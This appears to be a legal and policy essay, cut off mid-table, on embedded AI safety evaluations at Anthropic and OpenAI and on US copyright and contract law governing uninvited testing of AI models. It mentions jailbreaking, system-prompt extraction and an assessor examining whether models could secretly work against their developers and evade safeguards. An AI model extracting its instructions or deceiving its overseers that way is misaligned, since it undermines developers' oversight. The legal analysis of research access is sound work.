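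In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that both companies had privately sought significant control over publication because they feared evaluators would reveal trade secrets or take them to rivals. A person who knew of past dealings with the companies told Reuters that valuable secrets can overlap with the facts needed to judge a model's risks.

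Two days after that report, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for METR. The company said it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. Instead, it would show the evidence to outsiders and let them report their conclusions. It also said evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six METR staff received company equipment and workspace.

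Dmytro Sizov (2026), writing for the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, reported that Anthropic can't veto a METR report but can require METR to remove material in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Other evaluators have weaker rights. Anthropic acknowledged that it approves new evaluators' reports, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026).

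METR's first reports under close access came out on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews with employees and accepted no payment apart from free use of the models. For this work Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a much wider power than it had described in October. The assessment began in August, so earlier terms may have applied.

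METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the evaluators could share their main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic explained that this evidence "could accelerate other AI developers". Readers therefore have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

METR used its freedom to disagree with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but said those models might plausibly have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. No outsider with an ordinary account could have checked that, so access by agreement has advantages that unapproved testing lacks.

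### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would work within the company. They can publish, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

| Assessor | What it examines | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would catch them | Six people for four months; two public reports |
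| Goodfire | The internal workings of models, to monitor and debug training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers; also publishes findings |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results | Sets its own priorities within that run and the agreed access |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and similar behaviour | Six weeks; no payment; OpenAI approves the staff |

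Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the limits on the group's access. Transluce has editorial control over its report, but it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report. Transluce can ask for more access, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce said its access was "not comparable" to an employee's.

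Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats Apollo's right to explain its working conditions as an essential part of its deal with OpenAI. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. But OpenAI can't request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable, according to a statement by Apollo that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

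Mowshowitz praised the choice of assessors but argued that the programme falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September. He also thought Goodfire's part looked much like contract work. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that many AI safety researchers were also disappointed with the access.

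The larger problem with treating these agreements as a substitute for independent testing is their narrow scope. OpenAI chose the four organisations and agreed a subject with each, and the subjects mostly concern models in training or in use by its own staff. None of the four is examining whether ChatGPT treats job applicants differently based on their names, or whether an image generator reproduces other people's pictures. Transluce itself wrote that embedded assessments "cannot supplant other forms of public transparency, accountability, and oversight".

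### Researchers without an invitation

Other programmes are open to more people but cover less. OpenAI has a bug bounty for security flaws, and in March 2026 it added a separate one for safety problems. LLMBase's *OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty Program Targets AI Abuse and Agentic Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists prompt injection and data theft among the new programme's targets. IT Brief New Zealand saw the programme as a sign that companies now treat a model's behaviour, as well as its software, as a source of risk. A bounty is more useful to someone who has found a specific flaw than to someone who wants to measure how often a model gives bad medical advice and publish the rate.

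Anthropic's adjusted safeguards and Google's own testing programmes help some other researchers. OpenAI and Anthropic have also offered researchers free API credit, which mainly helps with the cost. A promise not to sue uninvited testers would cover many more people, and a company could make it without opening its offices or revealing unreleased models.

Even well-known institutions depend on the developer's consent. Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic declined in September 2026 to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute for testing. A university team planning a critical study has far less influence than that institute, and under the current terms it needs Anthropic's permission to test the model's safeguards.

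## Whether questioning a hosted model copies anything

Fair use is a defence to copyright infringement, so a tester who has copied nothing that copyright protects doesn't need *Sega* or *Connectix*. A court would therefore first ask who made a copy, and of what. The answer was clear in the console cases, because Accolade printed out Sega's code and Connectix loaded Sony's BIOS into its own computers. With AI models, the answer depends on what the tester does.

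### Prompting a hosted model

When someone sends a prompt to ChatGPT or Claude, the developer's or a cloud provider's servers run the model and send back text. The sender never loads the model. The servers copy its weights into memory to serve all their customers, whether or not a particular tester logs in.

In *Connectix*, the Ninth Circuit treated observing a program as copying because the engineer first had to load it onto a computer. That copying was the core of Sony's claim. A tester who makes no such copy only watches what a product does, which copyright law doesn't forbid.

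A developer could argue that the tester causes the server to copy the weights, and has no permission to do so after breaking the terms of service. But breaking a licence does not always infringe copyright. Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, cite a 2010 Ninth Circuit ruling, *MDY v. Blizzard*, which requires a link between the broken term and the copyright owner's rights, such as the right to make copies. A ban on safety testing has no obvious link to copying weights.

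### The Copyright Office's findings

The US Copyright Office considered hosted models in 2024, when supporters of AI research asked for an exemption from section 1201, the ban on circumventing access controls. That October, the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Office, recommended against the exemption. Her reasons mainly concerned section 1201, but she also considered which protected works testers use and whether that use is fair.

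The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) describes a hosted system as a model surrounded by other programs. These run the user interface, add text to prompts, filter inputs and outputs, and enforce usage limits. The Register thought copyright probably protected some of these programs, but she called the evidence about which works researchers reach "thin". Whether copyright protects the models was still unsettled. Even if copyright does protect them, she found it "not clear that users of SaaS [software as a service] systems ever access them", since another program may stand between the user and the model.

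She also found it unclear whether the researchers' conduct would support a prima facie infringement claim, one strong enough to require a defence. If it did, she wrote, "all four factors would therefore weigh in favor of fair use". Supporters of the exemption had argued that the research was non-commercial and concerned functional code, that papers reproduced little of the system, and that finding flaws could make the product more valuable.

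This helps testers less than it seems. The finding is conditional, and the Register doubted there was any infringement claim to defend against. She said the finding was "not sufficient" to justify the exemption, because she had concluded section 1201 did not apply. Even a clear win on fair use would not reopen a closed account or be a direct defense to a contract claim.

The fair use question also got little opposition. One group, filing as Joint Creators II, worried about access to creative works through DVD players, streaming services and video games. Many such objections became irrelevant once the Register limited her analysis to hosted AI systems, and no opponent addressed the amount copied. An AI company suing over its own product would probably argue much harder. The judge could find the Register's view persuasive but would not have to follow it.

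### The model's answers

A tester who saves an answer makes a copy, but copyright probably doesn't protect most of what a model writes, because US copyright law requires a human author. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the Copyright Office's refusal to register an image with no human author. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 2 March 2026, according to Ham, in *AI Generated Works Copyright*.

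The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025) applies the same rule to chatbots and image generators. It concludes that copyright doesn't cover purely AI-generated material, and that with current technology a prompt alone doesn't give the user enough control to count as the author. Henderson and Lemley think the developer has an even weaker claim to authorship, and that if an answer has a human author, it is probably the user.

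OpenAI and Anthropic are therefore probably giving up very little when they assign their rights in an answer to the user. The 2024 versions of their terms that Henderson and Lemley collected transferred only whatever rights, "if any", the companies had. Google said at the time that it wouldn't claim ownership of content made with Gemini. Midjourney told users that they owned their images, but businesses with revenue above $1 million a year had to buy a more expensive plan to own theirs.

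Some answers contain protected material, because a model can reproduce text or pictures from its training data. According to Mondaq's *Copyright Office Stakes Out Position on Use of Works for AI Training*, the Office believes that outputs substantially similar to a protected work "likely infringe the reproduction right". But the infringement claim belongs to the owner of the original work. When Southen and Marcus got near-copies of existing pictures from Midjourney, any copyright in the originals belonged to their owners, not to Midjourney.

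A tester who prints such a picture to show that a model copies has a good fair use argument based on criticism and research. *Sega* adds little to that argument, because the tester is not copying the picture to find out how a hidden program works.

### The system prompt

The developer of a hosted model has its most plausible copyright claim when a tester extracts the system prompt. The server makes the first copy when the model includes the prompt in an answer, and the tester makes another by saving the answer. A prompt written by people meets the human-authorship rule, and many prompts are long. Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis (2026), in *Configuration, Not Conscience*, studied 407 system prompts, mostly leaked or reconstructed, from 62 companies. Those for chat assistants averaged about 5,600 words.

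Copyright in such a prompt is probably thin, because much of the text sets out procedures. Patsakis and colleagues compare the prompts to configuration files. Using a simple automated classifier, they assigned about 58% of the words to passages about tools and protocols, and only about 5% to safety policy. These percentages are rough, because the classifier correctly labeled only 35 of the 48 passages they checked.

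Some of the wording may not belong to the company either. About half of the five-word sequences in a prompt for a coding tool from the Chinese company Tencent also appear in the prompt for Cline, another coding tool. The study can't show who copied whom, but a company can't claim copyright in text it took from somebody else.

*Sega* gives the tester some help, because a system prompt contains functional instructions that users can't see, and a tester can't read them without receiving a copy. But the *Sega* court was dealing with code that people cannot read, and it required the copying to be necessary. Anthropic publishes some of its system prompts, so a tester may not need to extract the same text. In five pairs that Patsakis and colleagues compared, though, Anthropic's published prompts averaged about 3,100 words and the leaked versions about 20,200. Most of the additional text was about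 tools, so a tester studying how Claude uses tools would have a better reason to extract the prompt than one studying the published safety rules.

The developer could also argue that its secret system prompt is unpublished. Sega made the same argument about its programs and lost because it sold its cartridges to the public. The court distinguished an earlier case about a medical school admission test, which its owner distributed only under tight restrictions. A secret system prompt is more like the test than the cartridges, so the developer's argument is stronger than Sega's. Under the copyright statute, a work's unpublished status doesn't by itself rule out fair use, but it would probably count against the tester.

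Even so, a developer may prefer claims other than copyright infringement. OpenEvidence (2025), a medical AI company, sued its competitor Pathway Medical for allegedly trying to extract OpenEvidence's system prompt. It alleged trade secret theft, computer fraud, circumvention, breach of contract, and violations of federal trademark law and state unfair-trade law, but not copyright infringement.

The case ended without a ruling on any of these claims. OpenEvidence dropped it in October 2025, after another company it was suing bought Pathway, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025). A single lawsuit against a competitor is weak evidence of how developers would treat a university, but it shows that a company can sue over a system prompt without bringing a copyright claim.

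### A downloaded app

The facts are closest to *Sega* when a tester unpacks an app that runs on a phone or computer. Such an app usually sends prompts to a hosted model, so it contains the code that prepares requests and displays answers, but not the model's weights. The tester copies that code, which copyright protects to the extent that people wrote it. Code that an AI wrote on its own would raise the same doubts about authorship as a chatbot's answer.

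Ordinary use of the app is unlikely to cause a copyright dispute, since the developer supplies the app for that purpose. Section 117 of the copyright statute also lets the owner of a copy of a program load it into a computer. But the *Sega* court held that this section does not cover disassembly, so a tester who disassembles the app must still rely on fair use.

Suppose a researcher suspects that an app secretly adds a user's location to each prompt. If the researcher can't detect this from outside, they have a good argument under *Sega* for disassembling the relevant code.

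### Downloaded weights

A tester who downloads and runs a model makes copies much as Connectix did. What remains unsettled is whether copyright protects the weights.

Henderson and Lemley think copyright probably doesn't protect a model's weights. Developers choose the training data and methods, but an automated process sets the individual weights. Henderson and Lemley compare this to prompting, which the Copyright Office likens to giving instructions to a commissioned artist. They also argue that a model's weights are functional because together they form a procedure for turning inputs into outputs.

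Copyright protects object code, which, like model weights, consists of numbers that people can't read. Henderson and Lemley distinguish the two on the ground that object code is a translation of something a programmer wrote, whereas nobody writes the weights. Wolters Kluwer's *Are AI models' weights protected databases?* raises the same difficulty about authorship, but also notes that copyright can protect a text written in an invented language. The lack of a human author is therefore a stronger objection to protecting the weights than their unusual form.

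A developer might instead claim copyright in the weights as a compilation of its training data. The US has no separate database right, so the developer would have to show creativity in selecting or arranging the data, and collecting whatever is available online would not be enough. A developer that carefully chose individual items would have a better claim to the dataset, but it would still have to show that the weights contain that selection. That argument would also help authors who say that the weights contain copies of their books.

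Meta has tried to use copyright law to control copies of its weights. In 2023 it sent takedown requests to unofficial sites hosting Llama, but gave up as the model spread and people began to contest the requests, according to Henderson and Lemley.

A tester needs *Connectix* only if copyright protects weights. Even then, the ruling is most useful to people testing downloadable models, who already need the least help. The Register found no example of research on these models being hindered by the restrictions that the exemption's supporters described.

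Authors whose work the model has memorised could also sue. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) argues that the copyright statute doesn't settle whether weights are a copy of the works used in training. According to Cline Williams' *U.S. Copyright Office Releases Part Three in Series on Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the Copyright Office asks whether the model has kept "substantial protectable expression" from a work. In *Andersen v. Stability AI* (2024), a court refused to dismiss a claim against a company that had downloaded and used a trained model. A researcher could face a similar claim, but could cite *Connectix* if they made the copy only to study how the model functions.

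### The university team's test

In step 2 of the six-step example, the team sends 20,000 prompts. Sending prompts doesn't copy the model's weights, no matter how many the team sends. The team does copy the answers it saves, but most of them probably have no copyright owner.

Step 3 gives the developer a real but modest copyright claim, because the team obtains part of the system prompt. The team has a stronger fair use defence if it needs that part to explain the model's behaviour and keeps no more than it needs.

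Copyright doesn't protect the aggregate results in step 6, because they are facts. If the model was Claude and the team broke the terms, Anthropic keeps any rights in the quoted answers, but ordinary AI-written answers probably have none. The team should still check its excerpts for lines from the system prompt, which may belong to Anthropic, and for passages the model has memorised from someone else's work.

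## Whether a US contract can take away a fair-use right

Fair use is not a defense to breach of contract, so the university team would have to show that its promise not to reverse engineer the model is unenforceable. The team's main argument would be preemption, the doctrine by which federal law, such as copyright, displaces conflicting or equivalent state law, such as contract law. A court may refuse to enforce a clause that gives the developer something too much like a copyright, or that takes away something Congress meant the public to keep.

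### Two kinds of preemption

Section 301 of the Copyright Act expressly displaces a state-law claim if the material is of a kind that copyright covers and the state-law right is equivalent to one of the copyright owner's exclusive rights, such as copying, adapting or distributing a work. A claim survives if the claimant must prove an "extra element" that an infringement suit would not require and that makes the claim different in kind. Having to prove that the defendant acted knowingly isn't enough, because that only narrows the claim.

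Courts disagree about whether a contractual promise is an "extra element" that keeps section 301 of the Copyright Act from blocking a claim (Skadden 2024). If it is, section 301 almost never blocks a contract claim, because every contract contains a promise. If it isn't, the court has to look at what the defendant promised. A promise not to copy a web page largely repeats what copyright law already requires, so section 301 is more likely to block a claim based on it than one based on a promise to pay for using the page.

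A developer can't avoid section 301 by conceding that copyright doesn't protect a model's answers. Henderson and Lemley point out that courts regularly apply the section to unprotected material too. If they didn't, a company could use contracts to recreate the rights that Congress withheld.

Under conflict preemption, which does not depend on section 301, federal law overrides state law that stands in the way of what Congress set out to do. A tester could therefore argue that a ban on reverse engineering defeats the purpose of fair use, whatever extra elements the claim contains. This argument is more natural for a tester than one under section 301, but courts have used it far less.

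### Bans on reverse engineering in court

The best appellate precedent for testers is *Vault v. Quaid* (1988). Vault sold floppy disks that protected other companies' programs from copying. A program on one of these disks would run only if the original disk was in the drive. Quaid studied Vault's protection software and sold a product that let people run copies without the original. Vault's licence forbade customers to decompile or disassemble its software, and a Louisiana statute expressly allowed such bans. The Fifth Circuit held that this part of the statute conflicted with the rights that section 117 of the Copyright Act gives the owner of a copy of a program, so it refused to enforce the ban.

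*Vault* is of limited help to testers. The trial judge had found that Louisiana would enforce Vault's take-it-or-leave-it licence only because of the special statute. The appeals court therefore did not have to decide whether a ban based on ordinary contract law, like those in AI developers' terms, would stand. Section 117 also gives no rights to users of a hosted model, because they don't own a copy.

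In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the Seventh Circuit was much more willing to enforce standard-form contracts. ProCD had spent more than $10 million compiling a database from over 3,000 telephone directories. It charged businesses more than consumers, and the licence in the consumer version allowed only non-commercial use. Matthew Zeidenberg bought the consumer version and resold the listings online. Judge Easterbrook assumed that copyright did not protect the listings but enforced the licence anyway. He reasoned that a contract binds only the people who agree to it, unlike copyright, which binds everyone. Henderson and Lemley note that he did not rule on conflict preemption, although the parties had briefed it.

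Easterbrook's distinction is less convincing when a company imposes the same terms on millions of people, because a promise required of every user binds nearly everyone who could study the product.

The Federal Circuit extended this approach to reverse engineering in *Bowers v. Baystate* (2003). Bowers sold an add-on for computer-aided design software under a licence that forbade reverse engineering. Baystate, a competitor, obtained copies and soon released a product with many of the same features. A jury awarded Bowers about $3.8 million for breach of contract, and the appeals court upheld the award. Judge Rader, who had approved of Atari's work on the peeled chips eleven years earlier, held that private parties are free to give up their right to reverse engineer software.

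Judge Dyk dissented. He accepted that a company can bargain away fair use in a negotiated contract, but not that a seller can remove it with printed terms that the customer must take or leave. He warned that if such terms could remove fair use, sellers could also use them to stop buyers from reselling their copies. He also saw no difference, for preemption, between a state statute that validates such terms, as in *Vault*, and general contract law that does the same.

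*Davidson v. Jung* (2005) is closer to AI testing because it involved a hosted service. The games company Blizzard ran Battle.net, where owners of its games could play each other online. Volunteers who were unhappy with Battle.net wrote a free substitute called bnetd. They learned how the games communicated with Blizzard's server partly by recording the messages exchanged. They had clicked to accept terms that forbade reverse engineering.

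In the trial court, intellectual property law professors filed a brief supporting the volunteers. They argued that *Bowers* was irrelevant because Baystate's conduct had not been fair use, and that the *Bowers* court had failed to consider conflict preemption. The Eighth Circuit considered conflict preemption and still enforced the ban. It distinguished *Vault* as a case about a state statute, and held that the volunteers had given up their right to reverse engineer by accepting the terms.

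*Davidson* is a bad precedent for testers because the volunteers lost even though they charged nothing and did much of their work by observing the service from outside. The Eighth Circuit's reasoning about consent did not depend on the fact that bnetd replaced Battle.net and let people play online with pirated games, though a tester could still argue that this distinguishes it from a bias audit. In *SAS Institute v. World Programming* (2017), the Fourth Circuit also upheld a finding of breach against a company that had studied how a rival's program behaved. The same dispute came out differently in Europe.

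Those courts' rulings don't bind courts in California. Federal courts there must follow the Ninth Circuit, whose ruling in *Altera v. Clear Logic* (2005) also favours developers. Altera's chip-design software produced files that customers had agreed to use only with Altera's chips. Clear Logic asked customers for these files so it could make competing chips. The Ninth Circuit held that copyright law did not preempt Altera's claim for interference with its contracts, because the restriction concerned use rather than copying. An AI developer could make the same argument about terms that limit what users do with a model's answers.

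### The website cases

Most recent preemption disputes involve companies that collect text from websites. Genius, a site where music fans transcribe song lyrics, accused Google of showing its transcriptions in search results. Genius didn't own the lyrics, so it couldn't sue for infringement and instead sued for breach of its terms of service. In *ML Genius v. Google* (2022), the Second Circuit held that copyright law preempted the claim because Genius was in effect trying to control copying.

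Judge William Alsup of the federal trial court in San Francisco went further in *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024). Bright Data collected public posts from the social network X and sold them. X's users own their posts and give X only a non-exclusive licence, so Alsup found that X had no right to stop others from copying them. He also found that enforcing X's terms would override fair use and give X control over material that Congress had left free, such as user names. Like Dyk, he distinguished a negotiated contract from "a massive regime of adhesive terms". In *X Corp. v. Bright Data is the Decision We've Been Waiting For*, a guest post on Eric Goldman's blog, the law professor Guy Rub praised the decision as one of very few to apply conflict preemption to terms of service.

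Alsup treated X's claims about access to its computers separately from its claims about copying. In November 2024 he let X revive the access claims after it alleged that scrapers had caused server failures and a "glitchy, lagged user experience", according to MediaPost's *X Corp. Can Revive Scraping Battle With Bright Data, Judge Rules*. He did not let X revive the claims about copied posts. *X Nears Deal In Contract, Antitrust Fight With Data Scraper* (Eslinger, 2025) reported that the court paused the case in June 2025 because the companies had reached a settlement in principle. A trial judge's ruling does not bind other judges, and a settlement makes an appeal unlikely.

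Judge Trina Thompson of the same court took a different view in *Reddit v. Anthropic*. Reddit alleges that Anthropic's bots collected its users' posts to train Claude, in breach of Reddit's user agreement. It sued in California state court for breach of contract and four other wrongs under state law. Anthropic moved the case to federal court, arguing that the claims were really about copyright, and on 30 March 2026 Thompson sent it back. She held that the contract claim had extra elements because the user agreement restricts methods of access and forbids conduct that impairs Reddit's systems, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2026).

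The order decided which court should hear the case, not whether Anthropic broke a contract. A defendant can normally raise preemption as a defence in any court. To move a case to federal court, the defendant has to show complete preemption, meaning that federal law displaces the state claim so thoroughly that the claim counts as federal from the start. Judges must resolve any doubt in favour of the state court. Reddit relied on the distinction between ordinary and complete preemption in its *Plaintiff's Notice of Motion and Motion to Remand Improperly Removed Action* (2025).

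Thompson wrote that the court "finds" Anthropic bound by the user agreement. But Rijo (2026) notes in *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court* that her statements rest on allegations that Anthropic had not yet had to answer on the merits. Anthropic argued preemption again before a state judge in August, according to the Daily Journal's *Reddit, Anthropic clash over copyright preemption at demurrer hearing* (2026).

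Another of Reddit's lawsuits shows that the test is unsettled. Thompson thought that bypassing technical safeguards helped make Reddit's unjust enrichment claim different from a copyright claim. A federal judge held that bypassing them did not make the claim different in Reddit's case against the scraping company SerpApi and the AI search company Perplexity, and dismissed Reddit's unjust enrichment and unfair competition claims under New York law, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026). Reddit made no contract claim in that case.

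### Why a ban on testing is different

Genius, X and Reddit objected to companies collecting text in bulk, most of it written or owned by other people. A ban on safety testing applies even if the tester copies nothing, so a judge applying section 301 would probably treat the ban as a restriction on use, as in *Altera*, and let the developer's claim proceed.

A tester who only sends prompts hardly needs fair use, so the contract takes no fair-use right away from them. They must instead argue more broadly that Congress left facts and functions free for anyone to learn. Judge Alsup accepted a version of this argument in *X Corp.*, but that case concerned posts that X already showed to the public, whereas a model's answer to a new prompt doesn't exist until the developer's servers produce it.

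The argument is stronger when the contract forbids an act that *Sega* would excuse. For example, terms that bar a researcher from disassembling an app to see what it does with location data take away a fair-use right. The researcher can then ask a California court to follow *Vault* and Dyk's dissent instead of *Bowers* and *Davidson*.

Henderson and Lemley are generally more optimistic about users' chances. They doubt that developers own the weights or the answers, and they think a contract claim meant to make up for that lack of ownership may be preempted. In 2025, they wrote that no model developer had yet sought damages or a court order under such terms, though some had suspended accounts. OpenEvidence brought a contract claim against Pathway that year, but no court ruled on it.

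Henderson and Lemley think bans on training competing models are the most vulnerable, because they resemble Genius's attempt to control how others reuse text it didn't own. They expect courts to be more willing to enforce "responsible use" terms, such as a ban on writing malicious code, because these protect the public from harm. Even those terms could fail if other judges adopted Alsup's reasoning, but Henderson and Lemley think courts should enforce them unless a company uses them to disguise commercial restrictions.

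OpenAI would call its ban on unsolicited safety testing a responsible-use term. A tester would answer that the ban also shields OpenAI from criticism. That answer is persuasive for a study of political slant or hiring bias, but much less so for one that extracts instructions for a nerve agent. Henderson and Lemley say that many AI terms deter good-faith research and cite this as a reason to leave them unenforceable, but that is an argument about what the law should be.

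They also suggest that developers have a selfish reason not to sue. A company that trains its models on scraped text benefits if copyright law overrides other websites' terms, so it might not want to argue the opposite when suing a tester. Anthropic is now in roughly this position, because it argues that copyright law preempts Reddit's claims. A tester sued by Anthropic would surely quote that argument, though Anthropic could reply that collecting other people's posts is different from jailbreaking a model.

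### Other objections to the contract

Someone who never agreed to the terms has no contract to break. According to Henderson and Lemley, the Ninth Circuit enforces terms that a user has to accept by clicking, but not terms that are only posted on a website. Sign-in pages that tell users they agree by continuing fall between these two cases. The university team accepted the terms in step 1, so this argument almost certainly won't help it.

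People who use a chatbot without an account have a better argument. In *Meta v. Bright Data* (2024), a judge held that Meta's terms did not stop Bright Data from collecting public Facebook and Instagram pages without logging in. A contract also does not bind people who never agreed to it, so a statistician who only analyses answers that somebody else collected has not breached the terms.

The copyright misuse defence would help a tester mainly if the developer sued for infringement, perhaps over a leaked system prompt. Courts can refuse to enforce a copyright when its owner uses it to control something the copyright doesn't cover. In *Alcatel v. DGI* (1999), the Fifth Circuit found misuse by a company that licensed its telephone-switching software only for use with its own equipment. The professors who supported the bnetd volunteers wanted the doctrine to apply to contract claims too, but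 the volunteers still lost.

California contract law, which is the most likely to apply, also lets a court strike out an unconscionable term. The user has to show both that the bargaining was unfair and that the term is unreasonably one-sided. Users can't negotiate a chatbot's terms, which is some evidence of unfair bargaining. One-sidedness is harder to show for a ban on jailbreaking, because the ban has an obvious safety purpose. Anthropic's requirement that users who break its terms cover its losses and legal fees would be easier to challenge. If that requirement covers fees in a contract suit between Anthropic and a user, California law would generally let a user who won the suit recover fees from Anthropic.

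A court may also refuse to enforce a promise when enforcing it would harm the public interest. A tester could argue that people who rely on AI for medical or legal advice need to know how often it is wrong. The developer would reply that the public also has an interest in keeping guardrails intact. Judges have a lot of discretion here, and a tester who chose low-risk prompts, stored the results safely and told the company about serious flaws would have a much better case.

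### Bans on publishing the results

Step 6, the publication of results, has more specific protection. The Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016 voids standard-form contract terms that stop individual customers from reviewing a product or penalise them for doing so. Protected reviews include any "performance assessment" or similar analysis, and that description fits a bias audit quite well. The Federal Trade Commission and state officials enforce the Act. Customers can't sue under it, but if the company sues them, they can argue that the clause is void.

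A researcher with a personal account could invoke the Act if Anthropic treated a critical paper as conduct causing "reputational harms". But the Act protects individuals, so it may not help if the university signed the contract. It applies to terms used in selling or leasing goods or services, and a company might argue that a free account involves neither a sale nor a lease. The Act also allows bans on disclosing trade secrets and confidential business information, which a developer would say include the team's excerpts from the system prompt.

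The Act does not protect the testing behind a review. Under the Act, OpenAI could not use its standard terms to forbid an individual customer from writing that ChatGPT is biased, but OpenAI could still object to the jailbreaking that revealed the bias.

Before the Act, New York's attorney general sued Network Associates, a security software company, over a notice that barred customers from publishing reviews or benchmark results without its consent. In 2003 a state court ordered the company to stop using the notice because its wording was deceptive. The ruling therefore does not establish a general right to publish test results.

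### What a developer could recover

A developer that proved a breach would still have to prove a loss, because contract damages are meant to compensate for one. MediaPost's *Judge Throws Out X's Claims Against Data Scraper* reports that Alsup said in *X Corp.* that California law does not allow a claim for a breach that caused no damage. Bowers could point to a rival product with features like his own. The university team sells nothing, and if it used a paid API, it has already paid for its 20,000 prompts. The developer could claim for the time its staff spent investigating, or for computing costs if the team used free accounts, but it would struggle to show that 20,000 prompts caused the kind of server trouble X alleged.

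Bad publicity could cost the developer far more, but the developer would have trouble recovering that loss from the tester. If the tester's report is accurate, customers leave because of how the model behaves, not because the tester breached the contract.

X tried to recover this kind of loss from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that had used a scraping tool to collect posts for its research on hate speech. X said the centre had broken its terms of service and that the centre's reports had driven away advertisers. A federal judge dismissed the case in March 2024, and Courthouse News reported that he considered the centre's work valid under the First Amendment. The centre is more like an independent AI tester than Accolade or Baystate is, because it was criticising X rather than competing with it.

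An earlier appeals ruling, *Food Lion v. ABC* (1999), supports the same conclusion. Television reporters had used false résumés to get jobs at Food Lion, a supermarket chain, and secretly filmed how it handled meat. The Fourth Circuit let Food Lion keep only $2 in damages, because the company could not recover for the harm the broadcast did to its business without meeting the constitutional standard for defamation. But Food Lion did not sue for breach of contract, and the Supreme Court has allowed people to sue journalists for breaking a promise.

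The developer might prefer a court order that stops the testing. To get one, it would normally have to show harm that money can't repair, which is more plausible if the team keeps extracting dangerous instructions than if it is counting biased answers. The First Amendment would make a court much more reluctant to forbid publication of the results.

If the team won on preemption, a court could not enforce the clause against it, but the win would not reopen the account closed in step 4. Neither would a win on fair use. Even Henderson and Lemley accept that the developer could still choose its customers.

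The best counterexample is *hiQ v. LinkedIn*. hiQ, which analysed public LinkedIn profiles, won a preliminary order that stopped LinkedIn from blocking its access, and the Ninth Circuit upheld that order in 2022. But anyone could view those profiles without an account, and hiQ's antitrust claims failed. Later that year the trial court found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment against it.

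The university team wants the model to generate new answers, which is asking for much more than access to existing pages. If the developer closes the account after the team has run all 20,000 prompts, the team can still publish its study and defend it in court. If the account closes after 5,000 prompts, the team will lack the other 15,000 answers even if it wins completely on preemption.

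## Whether safety filters count as access controls under US copyright law

A developer that can't prove that a breach of contract cost it money might sue under section 1201 of the copyright statute instead. Congress enacted the section in 1998, six years after *Sega*, to support the digital locks that copyright owners put on films, music and software. It forbids circumventing a technological measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. A company that wins such a claim doesn't have to prove a loss, because it can choose statutory damages of $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention. If a court counted each of the university team's 20,000 prompts as a separate act, the minimum would be $4 million. But the court would have to waive damages if a nonprofit university proved that it had no reason to think it was breaking the law.

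### What the section forbids

Circumventing a measure means descrambling or decrypting a work, or otherwise acting to "avoid, bypass, remove, deactivate, or impair" the measure, without the copyright owner's authority. A measure effectively controls access if, in its ordinary operation, a person has to apply information, a process or a treatment, with the owner's authority, to gain access to the work. A password is the simplest example, and a measure can qualify even if it is easy to defeat.

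Fair use may not be a defence to circumvention. Section 1201 preserves the defences to copyright infringement, but circumvention is a separate wrong that a person can commit without infringing anything. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), which concerned a program that decrypted DVDs, the Second Circuit rejected the argument that people may break encryption whenever they intend a fair use. The Federal Circuit was more lenient in *Chamberlain v. Skylink* (2004), a dispute over garage door openers, and required some connection between the circumvention and infringement. In *MDY v. Blizzard*, the Ninth Circuit declined to follow *Chamberlain* but left open whether fair use could ever excuse circumvention. If Sega sold encrypted cartridges today, Accolade might therefore win on the copying and still face a claim over the decryption.

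Congress anticipated that problem and wrote an exception for compatibility work. The Senate committee's report cited *Sega* as an example of the law the committee wanted to preserve. Two other permanent exceptions cover encryption research and security testing. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can also grant temporary exemptions on the Register's recommendation, and one of these covers good-faith security research.

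| Exception | What it allows | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Interoperability (permanent) | Getting past an access control to learn what another program needs to work with this one | A lawful right to use a copy of the program; compatibility as the sole purpose; information not already readily available; no infringement |
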